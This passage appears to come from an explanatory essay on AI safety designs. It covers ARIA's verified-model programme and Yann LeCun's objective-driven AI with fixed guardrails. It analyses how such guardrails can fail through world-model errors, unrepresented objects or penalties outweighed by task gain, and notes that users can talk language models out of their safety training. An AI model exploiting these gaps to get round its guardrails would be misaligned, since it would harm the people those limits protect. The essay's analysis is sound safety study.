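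The critics could reasonably see this as support for their view. ARIA gives other reasons, mainly the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber threats, and still hopes to extend the method to physical systems later. But the programme has not yet shown that anyone can build a trustworthy model of a complex physical or social domain.

Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools that help people inspect them. Her thesis also lists monitoring during use as an extra defence. In January 2026, Dalrymple, now the programme's technical adviser, told The Guardian that a complete guarantee of reliability might not arrive in time, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026). He said the most realistic course was technical work to control and limit the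 harm.

### LeCun's objective-driven design

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants to build safety into the planner. In a 2022 position paper and later talks, he described a design he calls *objective-driven AI*. The system perceives its surroundings, uses a learned world model to predict the results of possible actions, and chooses the actions that minimize an objective function. Part of that function measures progress on the task. Another part consists of *guardrails*, which the designers fix in advance and the system cannot change. V-JEPA 2, the robot planner that looked one action ahead, came from his group at Meta and uses the same basic method, but without such guardrails.

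LeCun argues that his proposed design would be safer than a language model. People can often get around a language model's safety training with a cleverly worded request. In LeCun's design, a request changes the task but not the guardrails, which the planner must satisfy every time it acts. This is a sensible answer to manipulation by users, but it does not address errors in the world model, because the guardrails apply to the results that model predicts.

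Suppose a household robot must not spill hot coffee on anyone, so it rejects any route on which its world model predicts a spill. It considers 100 quick routes, all of which would cause a spill, and one slow route that would not. The model recognises a spill 98% of the time. If its errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one quick route appears safe, in which case the robot takes it and burns someone even though the guardrail worked as designed.

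Guardrails can also check only what the world model represents. LeCun's world models predict in internal states that leave out unnecessary detail, as MuZero's do. If those states omit a vase, a guardrail against breaking vases can't detect that a plan would break it. Designers could train the model to represent whatever the guardrails mention, but they would have to know in advance what that is. If a guardrail is only a penalty and not an absolute limit, a large enough gain on the task can also outweigh it.

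Some guardrails do not depend on predictions. V-JEPA 2's planner could move the robot arm by at most about 13 cm at a time, and a simple program can enforce such a limit by checking only the command. The limit holds no matter how wrong the world model is, as long as the motors carry out the command correctly. But a 13 cm movement can still knock over a cup, and the planner relies on the world model to predict whether it will.
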